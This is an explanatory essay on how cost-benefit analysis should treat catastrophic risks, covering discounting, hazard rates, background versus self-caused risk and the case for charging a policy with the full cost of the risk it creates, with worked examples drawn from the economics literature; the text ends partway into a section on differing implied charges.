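# Discounting or full cost: how cost-benefit analysis should treat catastrophic risks that a policy itself creates

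## Discounting, hazard rates and cost-benefit analysis

Cost-benefit analysis is a method for judging whether a policy is worth adopting. The analyst lists the policy's good and bad effects, including those that arrive decades later, puts a money value on as many as possible, and compares the totals. Most of these effects, such as shorter journeys from a new road or cleaner air from a soot filter, are small relative to the society they affect. A few policies could also destroy that society, and it is less obvious where this danger belongs in the calculation.

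Suppose a new technology would bring benefits worth $100 billion a year, but using it carries a 0.1% chance each year of ending civilisation. Analysts already use a discount rate to give future benefits less weight than present ones. They could fold the risk into that rate by raising it 0.1 percentage points, on the grounds that each year's benefits arrive only if civilisation still exists. Or they could leave the rate unchanged and use the full-cost treatment, which counts the risk as a cost equal to the added probability of catastrophe times the value of everything the catastrophe would destroy. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same technology. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, illustrated such cases in a lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), with a bridge that halves everyone's travel time but has a tiny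 chance of collapsing with everyone on it.

### The world with and without the policy

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) measures a regulation's benefits and costs as the differences between two forecasts. One is the baseline, which EPA's *Setting the Foundation* (2024) defines as the best assessment of how the world would evolve without the proposed regulation. The other forecasts the world with the regulation in force.

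A policy's effect is the difference between the world with it and the world without it, which may not match the change from before the policy to after it. Suppose a city's air would become 20% cleaner over ten years anyway, because old cars wear out, and a new rule would make it 30% cleaner. The rule's benefit is the extra ten percentage points, but a before-and-after comparison would credit it with all 30. British transport planners also compare outcomes with and without a scheme. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.1 Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2026) adds that if conditions without a scheme would clearly become bad enough to make other improvements likely, the without-scheme forecast should include those improvements and their costs.

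The baseline is therefore a forecast of a changing future, and in principle it includes that future's dangers. EPA carries every baseline condition over into the policy forecast unless the policy would change it.

### Present value and the discount factor

Effects in different years need a common unit before anyone can add them up. The OECD's *Discounting*, a chapter in the intergovernmental organisation's manual on cost-benefit analysis and the environment, explains the unit with a bank account. If €1 in the bank grows to €(1 + r) in a year, then a promise of €1 next year is worth only 1/(1 + r) today, since that is the deposit that would produce it. Over t years the fraction becomes

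discount factor = 1 / (1 + r)^t

and the present value of a future benefit or cost is its amount times this factor. Adding up the present values of all the benefits and subtracting those of all the costs gives the policy's net present value. A policy passes the test if the result is above zero.

The discount rate, r, matters a great deal over long periods. EPA's *Discounting Future Benefits and Costs* (2024) gives the example of a programme whose benefits, worth $5 billion, arrive in 30 years. Their present value is $3.71 billion at a rate of 1%, $2.06 billion at 3% and $287 million at 10%. If the same benefits arrive in 100 years, their present value at 3% is $260 million.

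The present value of a benefit that recurs every year forever is the yearly amount divided by the discount rate, r. At a rate of 2%, the technology's $100 billion a year has a present value of $5 trillion. This method accounts for the 0.1% yearly chance of ending civilisation by raising the rate to 2.1%, which lowers the present value of the technology's benefits by about 5%, to $4.76 trillion.

Economists often discount continuously rather than in yearly steps. The discount factor after t years is then e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718 and r is slightly lower than the yearly rate (2.96% instead of 3%, for example).

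### The Ramsey rule

A standard way to choose the discount rate is a formula that takes its name from Frank Ramsey, who in 1928 asked how much a society ought to save:

r = pure time preference + (elasticity of marginal utility × consumption growth)

r is the return that just compensates society for giving up a unit of consumption today. An investment raises total welfare over time if it earns more than r and lowers it if it earns less. In an idealised economy r also equals the return on capital, so some governments, including the US government, take their discount rate from market returns instead of calculating it from the formula.

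Pure time preference is the rate at which welfare counts for less only because it comes later. *Discounting for climate change*, by Greaves, surveys in detail the old dispute over whether this rate should be above zero. The case for zero rests on impartiality, since curing a headache does the same good whatever the year. In a further argument for zero, a woman named Sarah could live in this century or the next. Her life would go slightly better in the next, and everyone else's would be unaffected. A positive rate can rank the later life as the worse outcome, although it is better for Sarah and worse for nobody. In defence of a positive rate, some philosophers and economists hold that people may favour their own generation, much as they may favour their own family. Kenneth Arrow also calculated that, under plausible-looking assumptions, a zero rate would oblige people to save more than two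 thirds of their income for successors who will probably be richer than they are. Some of Arrow's critics agree that this is too much to ask, but would solve the problem by raising the elasticity in the formula instead.

The elasticity of marginal utility measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. At an elasticity of 1, an extra pound does twice as much good for someone with half the income. At 2, it does four times as much. Consumption growth is the yearly rise in consumption per person. Multiplying the two gives the discount rate that applies because an extra pound will do less for our descendants than for us if they are richer. Even someone who cares about all generations equally would discount for this reason.

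Disagreements over these inputs lead to disagreements over policy. Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics discounted future welfare at 0.1% a year and assumed an elasticity of 1 and growth of 1.3%, which gives a total discount rate of 1.4%. In 2008, William Nordhaus used 1%, an elasticity of 2 and growth of 2%, which gives 5%. A billion dollars of climate damage a century from now has a present value of about $247 million at Stern's rate and under $7 million at Nordhaus's. Greaves attributes their disagreement over how much to spend on cutting emissions almost entirely to this difference in discount rates.

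The rule has limits that matter for catastrophes. It applies only to marginal projects, which are too small to alter the path of the whole economy, and in its basic form it assumes no uncertainty. It also takes the size of the future population as given, but a policy that might end civilisation could change that size.

Analysts have often included the risk of catastrophe in the number they enter for pure time preference. The OECD separates a preference for welfare today from "life chances", the possibility that a catastrophe will eliminate society before the benefits arrive. In Britain, HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) likewise lists an allowance for catastrophic risk alongside pure time preference. This allowance reflects a judgement about how likely society is to survive, not how much its future welfare matters, so someone who rejects pure time preference could still include it.

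### Hazard rates and survival

The hazard rate is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The condition is needed because civilisation can end only once. A 1% hazard every year gives about a 63% chance of destruction over a century, rather than 100%, because each year's hazard applies only if civilisation has survived until then.

The survival probability is the chance that no catastrophe has happened by a given date. It starts at 1. Over a short stretch of time dt, a hazard rate h removes a fraction h × dt of whatever survival probability remains. Repeating this step continuously gives

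survival probability = e^(−H)

where H is the cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over the whole period. If the rate is constant, H is simply the rate times the length of the period. The probability of catastrophe is whatever is left over, 1 − e^(−H).

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of rules for slowing AI development, gives the example of a hazard of 1% a month for a year. The cumulative hazard H is then 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. Adding up the twelve monthly figures would give 12%, which is slightly too high. The gap widens as the cumulative hazard grows: a value of 1 gives a 63% probability of catastrophe, and a value of about 1.39 gives 75%. A hazard rate, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. In Gan's scenario of unrestrained development, the rate climbs to 1.2 a month, and a full month at that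 level would mean about a 70% chance of catastrophe.

For the technology with a 0.1% yearly danger, the probability of catastrophe is about 1% after ten years, 9.5% after a century and 63% after a thousand years. If the rate never falls, catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) state in *Existential Risk and Growth* that civilisation has some chance of lasting indefinitely only if the cumulative hazard over all future time is finite. The hazard rate must therefore fall towards zero fast enough to keep that total finite. A rate that starts at 1% a year and then shrinks by 2% a year would meet this condition, because its cumulative hazard never exceeds 0.5. The chance that the catastrophe ever happens then stays below 40%.

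Survival enters the economist's measure of welfare as a multiplier. In the version that the Australian Treasury published with Leigh's lecture, total welfare is the expected value of

∫ e^(−ρt) × u(c) × S dt

where u(c) is the welfare that people get from their consumption at time t, ρ is the rate at which that welfare loses weight, and S equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A recession lowers c for some years, after which it recovers. Extinction sets S to zero for good, and every later year drops out of the sum. Seen from today, the expected value of S is the survival probability. With a constant hazard rate h that is e^(−ht), which has the same form as the discount factor e^(−ρt), and this likeness is what makes it possible to fold a hazard into a discount rate at all.

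### One-off and ongoing risk, background and self-caused risk

Ongoing risks accumulate for as long as a condition lasts, while one-off risks come from taking a particular step. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called them state risks and step risks. An asteroid strike is an ongoing risk. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, points out that an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody tries to deflect it. Gan's example of a one-off risk is training a stronger AI model whose properties nobody yet knows. That danger depends on how far the developers advance, not on how long they take.

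Ongoing hazards and one-off risks respond differently to delay. Ten more years of exposure to an ongoing hazard of 0.1% a year adds about one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. Delaying a step that carries a one-off risk of 1% leaves the risk at 1%, unless somebody uses the ten years to make the step safer. Many technologies carry both. In Gan's model, an AI developer incurs a one-off risk with each advance and an ongoing risk from operating the models it already has.

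Background risk is catastrophic risk that is the same whichever option society chooses. For nearly every policy, this includes the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of possible causes, classes both as exogenous, meaning broadly unrelated to human activity, and reports some doubt that even an impact like the one 66 million years ago would kill everyone.

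The natural hazard rate appears to be very low. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, reasoned from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has already lasted at least 200,000 years. By the survival formula, the chance of lasting that long would have been less than one in a million if the natural hazard were 1 in 14,000 a year, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 the chance would have been about 10%, which makes higher rates unlikely. The longer record of the genus *Homo* suggests that the true rate is probably below 1 in 870,000, in which case the technology's 0.1% would be at least 870 times as large.

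Self-caused risk is the difference in catastrophic risk between adopting a policy and not adopting it. It can be smaller than the total risk from the technology. Suppose a country's neighbours would use the technology in any case, exposing everyone to a hazard of 0.04% a year, and the country's own use would raise the total to 0.1%. Over a century, the probability of catastrophe is 3.9% if the country abstains and 9.5% if it joins in. The self-caused risk of joining in is therefore about 5.6 percentage points. The other 3.9% is background risk for that country's decision, although humans are responsible for all of it.

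Whether a hazard counts as background risk therefore depends on the choice being made. Asteroid strikes are background risk for a decision about a motorway, but not for a decision about whether to build a system that deflects asteroids. The system would lower the hazard, so its self-caused risk would be negative.

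## When a risk of catastrophe belongs in the discount rate

Including a risk of catastrophe in the discount rate gives exactly the right answer if no option changes the risk, the catastrophe destroys everything the options affect, and the risk is known and constant over time. A short derivation shows why each condition is needed.

### From a survival probability to a discount rate

Suppose a policy will give people welfare u(c) at time t, provided that society still exists. With a constant extinction hazard h, the chance of that is e^(−ht), so the expected welfare is e^(−ht) × u(c). Pure time preference at a rate ρ multiplies this by e^(−ρt), and the two factors combine:

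e^(−ρt) × e^(−ht) = e^(−(ρ + h)t)

An analyst who ignored extinction but discounted welfare at ρ + h instead of ρ would therefore reach the same total.

The hazard enters the Ramsey rule in the same way. An extra pound at time t does good only if somebody is there to spend it, and it does less good if that person is richer. The discount rate for benefits measured in money becomes

r = ρ + h + (elasticity of marginal utility × consumption growth)

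The best-known use of this formula is in Stern's 2007 review of climate economics. Stern rejected pure time preference, so the review discounted future welfare by 0.1% a year solely to allow for extinction. The imaginary technology carried the same annual risk, so the chance of extinction within a century is again about 9.5%. This discount rate barely matters for a 30-year project, because it lowers the weight on the final year's benefits by only 3%.

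Nobody has measured this hazard. Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), an independent report for the British Treasury, quotes a survey respondent who thought Stern's figure looked "sort of pulled out of thin air". The report also shows how to convert a belief about survival into a hazard rate. If S is the chance of surviving for T years, the constant annual hazard is −ln(S)/T. A 50% chance of surviving a century implies a hazard of about 0.7% a year, seven times Stern's figure.

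### Individual deaths and human extinction

The idea of weighting welfare by survival comes from the economics of individual lifetimes. Freeman and Groom credit it to Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*. *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, a later paper that builds on one of Yaari's cases, gives a simple version in which a consumer adds up the welfare from each period's consumption, weights each period by the chance of still being alive, and applies no other discount. Someone with a constant 1% annual risk of dying would therefore discount future welfare at 1% a year, even with no impatience.

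A society's death rate is not a reason to discount a policy's future benefits, because when one person dies, others are still there to receive them. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models both individual death and human extinction. Each year, everyone faces a chance M of human extinction, and each person faces a separate chance m of dying if humanity survives. A selfish individual multiplies next year's welfare by (1 − M)(1 − m), because either event would be fatal to that person. A planner who cares about all generations, in a society where births replace deaths, multiplies it by 1 − M alone.

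With an extinction risk of 0.1% a year and a death rate of 1%, the selfish individual gives welfare a century from now a weight of 0.33, while the planner gives it 0.90. Population growth lowers the discount rate further if the planner counts everyone's welfare in full.

Freeman and Groom illustrate the mistake with two imaginary societies. Everyone in one dies at 65 and everyone in the other at 70, and a newborn immediately replaces each person who dies. The two populations are constant and equally well off at every date. Discounting at individual death rates would nevertheless give future welfare less weight in the first society, only because different people would be enjoying it. That would make sense for a planner who cared only about people alive today, but not for one who cared about society as a whole.

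The risk that an individual dies is easy to confuse with the risk that everyone does, because the two rates can look alike. In a country where 1% of people die each year, births and immigration can keep the population steady for centuries, but a 1% annual risk of extinction would more likely than not leave nobody alive within a century. Analysts should still count individual deaths, but as effects of a policy rather than in the discount rate. If a hospital lengthens people's lives, for example, the analyst counts the extra years as a benefit.

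### Why the conditions matter

Take two options, A and B, that an analyst wants to compare. If catastrophe has not happened by time t, they produce welfare of u_A and u_B. If it has happened, welfare is v under either option. Writing S for the chance of survival, the expected welfare at time t is

- under A: S × u_A + (1 − S) × v
- under B: S × u_B + (1 − S) × v

Subtracting one from the other leaves S × (u_A − u_B), because v, the value of the world after the catastrophe, cancels out. If the hazard is constant, S is e^(−ht), which gives the discount rate ρ + h as before. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, gives a proof along these lines. The proof doesn't require v to be zero, only that v and S are the same whichever option society chooses.

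S differs between options if one of them changes the hazard. Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2017), in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, compared a future of unrestrained emissions with a policy that limits warming to 3°C. They started with an extinction hazard of 0.1% a year and left out all other climate damage. When the hazard was the same in both futures, unrestrained emissions ranked higher, because cutting emissions cost money without reducing the risk of extinction. The ranking reversed when each degree of warming beyond 1°C added as little as one in ten million to the yearly hazard. When each degree added one in a million, a 2°C limit did better than the 3°C limit.

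These results depend on adding up the welfare of everyone who will ever live. They also depend on an assumed link between warming and extinction, because there are no data to estimate it. Still, they show that a small change in the hazard is enough to make the discount rate give the wrong ranking.

This condition also limits the paradox in Growiec and Prettner's title. They argue that people who learn of a greater extinction risk become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. They exempt only measures that people believe will lower the risk. But nearly all spending on prevention is meant to do that, so the argument applies more naturally to ordinary saving, which doesn't change the risk.

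The value v differs between the options if some of a policy's effects outlast the catastrophe. Mintz-Woo's example is a plague that is equally likely under every climate policy. The harm it does depends on how many people there are to infect, which earlier climate policies may have changed, and no adjustment to the discount rate can capture that difference. The value v can differ even when the catastrophe is human extinction. A nature reserve might go on benefiting its animals after the last human has died, so an analyst who counts animal welfare should not discount that benefit for human extinction.

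A constant discount rate cannot represent a hazard that changes over time. If a hazard starts at 1% a year and shrinks by 2% a year, as in the earlier example, the chance of surviving 500 years is about 61%, but discounting at a constant 1% would give benefits at that date a weight of only 0.007. A one-off risk fits even less well. If a step taken next year carries a 1% chance of extinction, every later year should have a weight of 0.99, whether it is ten years away or a thousand. Treating the danger as 0.01% a year forever would give the thousandth year a weight of 0.90. In both cases, the analyst can instead weight each year by the chance of surviving to it.

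Stern's constant 0.1% a year is a strong assumption about the distant future, because it implies only about a 1 in 22,000 chance that humanity lasts another 10,000 years. Someone who expects the danger to fall once humanity survives a risky period should give the far future much more weight.

The hazard rate must also be known, because averaging several possible rates gives the wrong survival probability. If the hazard is equally likely to be zero or 2% a year, society has a 57% chance of surviving a century, compared with 37% at the average rate of 1%. Finally, the hazard should not depend on how well the economy is doing. Freeman and Groom, following the economist Partha Dasgupta, recommend modelling a hazard directly if it varies with consumption or social conditions. For example, if society is most likely to collapse when people are poor, an analyst cannot calculate the probability of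 survival and the level of consumption separately and then multiply them.

### Catastrophes that leave survivors

A risk of extinction raises the discount rate, because there may be nobody left to benefit from what we save. But most disasters would leave somebody alive, and if the survivors would be poor, the risk can lower the rate, because an extra pound does more good for someone who has little.

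Freeman and Groom consider a benefit that arrives in ten years. They assume pure time preference of 0.5%, an elasticity of 1 and average growth of 2% a year, with some ordinary variation. Without any risk of disaster, the discount rate for a benefit that is certain is 2.46%. When they add a 2% chance that consumption will instead shrink by 5% a year for the whole decade, the rate falls to 2.26%. Part of the fall comes from lower expected growth. The rest comes from caution, because savings do the most good in the worst futures, and a small chance of a very bad one therefore raises their value by more than the fall in average growth alone would.

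If the 2% chance in this example is of extinction instead of hardship, the rate rises to 2.66%. Extinction therefore raises the rate by about 0.2 percentage points, while an equal chance of hardship lowers it by about the same amount. If the 2% were split about evenly between the two, the effects would cancel and the rate would return to 2.46%.

So an analyst who knows only the probability of a "catastrophe" does not know whether to raise or lower the discount rate. The hazard of 0.7% a year, for example, comes from a fifty-fifty chance that humanity survives the century, which Freeman and Groom, and also Mintz-Woo, attribute to the astronomer Martin Rees. But the sentence that Freeman and Groom quote from Rees is about whether our present civilisation will survive "without a serious setback". Many serious setbacks would leave survivors, and those are a reason to lower the rate. Only the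 part of the 50% that Rees would assign to extinction belongs in h.

### Discounting for time or for probability

The philosophers Derek Parfit and John Broome both opposed discounting future welfare, including discounting it for probability. Mintz-Woo sets out their arguments before replying to them. Parfit objected that a discount rate based on probability "mis-states our moral view". Distant harms may be less likely than near ones, but a discount rate makes it look as if they matter less. Broome would rather list the possible futures, give each a value and a probability, and add up the results. This method makes the analyst's assumptions clear and works for any kind of event.

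Mintz-Woo replies that a present value is not meant to measure how much a future person matters. It is sensible to value a coin toss that pays £10 for heads and nothing for tails at £5 beforehand, even though it never pays £5. Similarly, an analyst can weight a future person's welfare at 0.9 because there is a 10% chance that the policy will make no difference to it, while holding that the person's welfare matters as much as anyone's.

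We can tell the two kinds of discounting apart by supposing people learned for certain that humanity would survive until 2300. The allowance for extinction before that date would disappear, but pure time preference would not change. Parfit's concern about labels is therefore reasonable. If a government publishes a single figure called "time preference" and part of it is a forecast of extinction, readers cannot tell which part to revise when the forecast changes. That is a reason to report the two numbers separately, but it does not make the sum ρ + h wrong.

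Broome also argued that discounting makes the badness of an event depend, absurdly, on when the person judging it lives. People living before Julius Caesar, if they discounted the future, could have judged the World Wars less bad than Caesar's wars, although the World Wars did far more harm. Mintz-Woo answers that those people would have been unsure whether the later wars would happen or whether they could affect them, while we have no such doubt about the past. Broome's example is much more damaging to ordinary rates of pure time preference than to a small allowance for extinction. At 0.1% a year, a harm 2,000 years away keeps about 14% of its weight, so a war more than about seven times as bad would still count for more. At 1% a year, it keeps only about two billionths.

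Mintz-Woo accepts that listing every possible future would be ideal, and that the two methods give the same answer when the conditions hold. The case for using a discount rate is practical. Broome's method requires a value for human extinction, and moral theories disagree about whether that value is zero, nonzero or undefined. If extinction would be equally bad whichever climate policy came before it, its value cancels out when the policies are compared, so nobody has to settle what it is.

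The same reasoning covers some events that are not disasters, because the discount measures only the chance that a policy's benefits will end. In a tentative estimate for climate policy, Mintz-Woo starts with Stern's 0.1% a year for extinction. Mintz-Woo then adds 0.01% for the chance that humanity leaves Earth for other planets, which might be good for humanity but would mean that cutting emissions on Earth no longer helped anyone. Another 0.01% is for futures in which people stay on Earth but the climate no longer affects them, perhaps because they live under domes. The total is 0.12% a year.

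Adding the hazard to the discount rate undervalues a project whose benefits survive the catastrophe. Suppose a country stores seeds and tools that will provide 100 units of welfare in 50 years if society is intact, or 500 if industrial society has collapsed by then, because survivors will need them badly. The hazard of collapse is 0.5% a year, which gives a 22% chance of collapse within 50 years, and pure time preference is zero. Adding the hazard to the discount rate values the store at 78 units, as if it would be useless after a collapse. Broome's method adds 22% of 500, for a total of about 188. Discounting the original 100 units would give the same answer only at a rate of about −1.3% a year.

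Mintz-Woo's principle also gives 188 rather than 78. The store makes a great deal of difference after a collapse, so under the principle the analyst must model the collapse explicitly. The mistake arises when an analyst applies a rate worked out for other projects to the store without checking which risks it includes. Even the 0.12% for climate policy would be slightly wrong for vaccine research, because settlers could take the vaccine with them to another planet. Which events belong in the discount rate depends on the project, and Mintz-Woo adds that no event meets the conditions perfectly outside a simplified model.

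## The case for charging a policy with the risk it creates

Adding the risk of catastrophe to the discount rate can make a harmful policy look beneficial when the policy itself changes that risk.

### A worked example

Suppose a society enjoys 100 units of welfare a year, forever, and discounts future welfare at 2%. Its future has a present value of 100/0.02, or 5,000 units. A proposed policy would add 5 units a year but also create a 0.2% chance each year of a catastrophe that destroys everything.

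An analyst who folds this risk into the discount rate would raise the rate to 2.2% and apply it to the policy's benefits:

5 / 0.022 = +227

The policy looks worthwhile. But if the analyst compares the whole future with the policy to the whole future without it, the result is

105 / 0.022 − 100 / 0.02 = 4,773 − 5,000 = −227

The two answers differ because the first calculation leaves out the 100 units a year that society already had. The new hazard lowers the value of those units from 5,000 to 4,545, because society must now survive it to receive them. The policy therefore brings benefits worth 227 and does damage worth 455. It is a coincidence that the two answers are the same size with opposite signs.

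How much risk would the benefits justify? Write W for existing welfare, b for the policy's yearly benefit, ρ for the discount rate and h for the hazard that the policy creates. The difference between the two futures is

(W + b)/(ρ + h) − W/ρ = (b − h × W/ρ) / (ρ + h)

Since W/ρ is the value of the whole future without the policy, h × W/ρ is the expected loss from each year of exposure. Here it is 0.2% of 5,000, or 10 units a year, against a benefit of 5. This is the full-cost treatment. The policy breaks even when b equals h × W/ρ, which gives

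break-even hazard = ρ × b/W

In the example, that is 2% × 5/100, or 0.1% a year. The policy's hazard is twice that, so the damage is twice the benefit.

Adding the risk to the discount rate never produces a break-even point, because 5/(0.02 + h) is positive however large the annual hazard h is. At a hazard of 50% a year, society would probably not survive two years, yet this method would still value the policy at +9.6.

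A lower discount rate makes the test stricter. At 1% the break-even hazard falls to 0.05% a year, and at 5% it rises to 0.25%. A low rate usually favours policies with lasting benefits, but here it raises the cost of the risk by more than it raises the value of the benefits. This is because the danger continues every year, and each year's danger threatens all the years that follow.

If the policy carried a one-off risk instead, it would break even at a risk of about 4.8% whatever the discount rate, because discounting would shrink the 105 units and the 100 units in the same proportion.

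The formula also applies to the technology that brings $100 billion a year and a 0.1% hazard. Adding the risk to the discount rate reduced the technology's value by only about 5%. But at a discount rate of 2%, it passes the full-cost test only if everything civilisation stands to lose is worth less than $2 trillion a year, which is under a tenth of US economic output.

The same mistake makes protection look worthless. Suppose society already faces the 0.2% hazard and could remove it by giving up 5 units a year. If it does nothing, its future is worth 100/0.022, or 4,545. If it removes the hazard, its future is worth 95/0.02, or 4,750, a gain of about 205 units. An analyst who counts only the 5 units given up each year, discounted at the original 2.2%, would find a loss of 227. Society could give up as much as about 9.1 units a year and still gain.

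If the appraisal of a safety programme showed no benefits, an analyst would probably notice that something was missing. A missing cost is easier to overlook when a policy creates risk, because the appraisal still shows real benefits.

### The premises

The argument for the full-cost treatment rests on three premises:

1. Cost-benefit analysis should compare the world with a policy to the world without it.
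2. The policy changes the chance that society survives.
3. The catastrophe would destroy everything that society would otherwise have enjoyed, and not only what the policy added.

To see what follows, let S₀ be the chance of surviving to some future date without the policy, and S₁ the chance with it. People who are alive then will have welfare u without the policy and u + b with it. The policy changes expected welfare at that date by

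S₁ × (u + b) − S₀ × u = S₁ × b − (S₀ − S₁) × u

An analyst who folds the hazard into the discount rate calculates only S₁ × b. This omits (S₀ − S₁) × u, the added probability that society has perished by that date times the welfare that people would otherwise have had. The omitted cost is zero for a background risk, because S₀ equals S₁, but it can exceed the benefit when the policy creates the risk. In the example, the benefit summed over all years is 227 and the cost is 455.

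Analysts can usually value only what a policy changes at the margin and take the rest of society as given, because whatever the policy leaves alone is the same with or without it and cancels out. But a policy that endangers society puts the rest of society at risk too, so analysts can't take it as given. The shortcut is therefore not a good reason to reject a premise of the argument for charging the policy with that risk.

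Whether a policy changes the chance of survival is a factual question, and it may not if a rival would create the same danger anyway. The third premise fits extinction but not a disaster with survivors, and some moral views give no weight to people who would never be born. These points reduce the charge for the risk but don't remove it. If the catastrophe would permanently halve welfare instead of ending it, the break-even hazard doubles to 0.2% a year, and the policy in the example just breaks even.

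### Are the two methods equivalent?

An economist might object that the two methods are the same, because the comparison of whole futures also put the hazard in the discount rate when it divided 105 by 0.022.

This is correct. An analyst can put a self-caused risk in the discount rate as long as each option's whole stream of welfare gets its own hazard. In the example, that means 2.2% for the world with the policy and 2% for the world without it. The error comes from using one rate for every option, or from discounting only the project's own benefits, which amounts to the same thing:

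105 / 0.022 − 100 / 0.022 = 5 / 0.022 = +227

No other common rate would help, since 5 divided by any positive rate is positive.

An analyst who prefers to keep the policy's benefits and costs separate can also reach −227. One way is to charge the policy 0.2% of the 5,000 units that the future would be worth without it, which is 10 units a year, and discount the net loss of 5 at 2.2%. Another is to charge 0.2% of the 4,773 units that the future is worth with the policy, about 9.5 a year, and discount the net loss at 2%. Charging 10 units and discounting at 2% would give −250, which slightly overstates the loss because it charges for the catastrophe even in years that society might not reach.

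All the correct versions need a value for the whole future, which analysts did not need when the risk was a background one. An analyst can avoid choosing that value by discounting only the policy's own benefits, but is then in effect assuming that society has nothing else to lose.

### Models in which conduct changes the hazard

Economists have studied self-caused catastrophes for about fifty years. In *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects*, Cropper (1976) modeled a society that consumes nuclear energy and accumulates radioactive waste. If the waste exceeds an unknown threshold, welfare falls to zero. Expected welfare is therefore the welfare from consumption times the chance that the waste is still below the threshold, and each extra unit of energy lowers that chance.

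In this version the disaster can be temporary, because the waste decays and welfare then recovers. Two levels of pollution may satisfy the conditions for an optimum, and which one society should aim for can depend on the initial level. Beyond a certain point, more waste adds less and less to the probability of disaster, so cleaning up may no longer be worth the cost.

Cropper also modelled a permanent disaster. Society lives off a resource of unknown size that has no substitute, and welfare drops to zero forever when the resource runs out. Under the best plan, consumption grows each year at the rate

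[−ρ + γ × (U/U′ − C)] / elasticity of marginal utility

where C is consumption, U is the welfare it brings, U′ is the extra welfare from one more unit, and γ is the chance of running out for each further unit that society uses. A negative result means that consumption falls.

The yearly hazard, γ × C, acts in the formula like a higher discount rate, which encourages people to consume while they can. The opposing term, γ × U/U′, is the risk multiplied by the current welfare at stake, measured in units of consumption. In this model it always exceeds γ × C, because the first units of consumption do more good than the last, which makes U/U′ larger than C. With a discount rate of 2% and an elasticity of 0.5, society would reduce its use of a known stock by 4% a year. If the stock had a 1% chance of running out this year, society would plan to reduce its use by only 2%, leaving more of the resource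 for later.

Caution of this kind does not always help later generations. In one case that Cropper worked out, the conditional chance of running out stays constant and society plans to use the same amount every year. Society then exhausts any finite stock sooner than it would if it knew the stock's size.

Clarke and Reed (1994), in *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse*, considered an irreversible catastrophe whose risk depends on how much pollution has built up. Much of the later literature on climate catastrophe uses this structure. Tsur and Zemel (2008), in *Endogenous Discounting and Climate Policy*, applied it to an economy that can run on fossil or clean energy. Fossil emissions add to a stock of greenhouse gases, Q, and the hazard h(Q) rises with the stock. The discount rate is again the Ramsey rule with a hazard added,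 but here society can lower the hazard by cutting emissions. To use this formula correctly, a planner has to choose emissions and the discount rate together.

### A tax on added hazard

In an earlier paper, Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Regulating Environmental Threats*, worked out how much emitters should pay. Economists call a tax Pigouvian, after Arthur Pigou, if it equals the harm that an activity does to others. For a catastrophe that ends all economic activity, and an economy that has settled into a steady state, the tax on each unit of emissions is

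tax = h′(Q) × u(c)/(ρ + h) × 1/u′(c) × 1/(ρ + h + δ)

The first factor, h′(Q), is the hazard that one more unit of pollution adds. The second is the value of society's whole remaining future, as in the worked example. Dividing by u′(c), the value of an extra unit of consumption, converts the loss from welfare into goods. The last factor accounts for how long the pollution lasts, and δ is the share of it that decays naturally each year.

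The tax is the added probability of catastrophe times the value of everything the catastrophe would destroy. The full-cost treatment applies only if emissions affect the hazard. Otherwise h′(Q) is zero and so is the tax, even if the hazard is large. The risk of an asteroid strike, for example, would still raise the discount rate, but it would not justify a tax.

People in an unregulated market save less than they otherwise would because they know that society may not survive. But they treat the hazard they create together as background risk, because each has little reason to consider how their own emissions affect it. Suppose a firm can earn 5 units a year from an activity that creates the 0.2% hazard, and its owners enjoy only 1 of society's 100 units of welfare. Their expected loss is 0.2% of 1/0.02, or 0.1 units a year, so they gain by going ahead, although society as a whole loses 10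 units a year. The tax corrects this, and Tsur and Zemel prove that if the government returns the revenue in equal lump sums, people's decisions about saving and energy will match the best plan.

In their numerical example, the market settles at a catastrophe hazard of 0.17% a year, while the optimum is 0.01%. At those rates, the chance of catastrophe reaches roughly 64% within 600 years under the market and within 10,000 years under the optimum. To reach the optimum, society uses 77% less fossil energy and more than four times as much clean energy. The tax makes up about three quarters of the cost of the remaining fossil energy.

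The optimum is worth 42% more than the market outcome, but welfare in any given year is only 8% higher. Most of the gain comes from society's better chance of surviving, which an analyst who looked only at yearly welfare would miss. The numbers are illustrative, and they depend on a pure time preference of only 0.5% a year, which gives the distant future a lot of weight.

They also depend on where zero lies on the scale of welfare. Adding the same amount to welfare in both futures normally leaves the difference between them unchanged, but Tsur and Zemel point out that this isn't so when policy affects survival. If life in the worked example were better by a further 100 units a year under either option, the policy would lose about 682 units instead of 227. An analyst therefore has to judge how good it is that people exist at all, as well as how much better off a policy makes them.

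Economic growth strengthens the case for eliminating the hazard. Tsur and Zemel find that the tax only reduces emissions in an economy that doesn't grow, but that in a growing economy the best policy ends them at some finite date, while an unregulated market eventually emits as much as is profitable. This is because a richer society has more to lose, while the extra cost of clean energy over fossil energy never exceeds a fixed amount. Their tax eventually rises at a rate equal to the elasticity of marginal utility times the rate of economic growth. With an elasticity of 2 and growth of 2%, it would double about every 17 years. They acknowledge that this strong result depends heavily on their assumptions, particularly that the price of clean energy is constant and that policy doesn't affect growth.

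### The same discount rate can imply very different charges

Even if market returns give the right discount rate for ordinary projects, they don't reveal how much society should pay to avoid creating a catastrophic risk. In *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2013) showed this with two imaginary planners.

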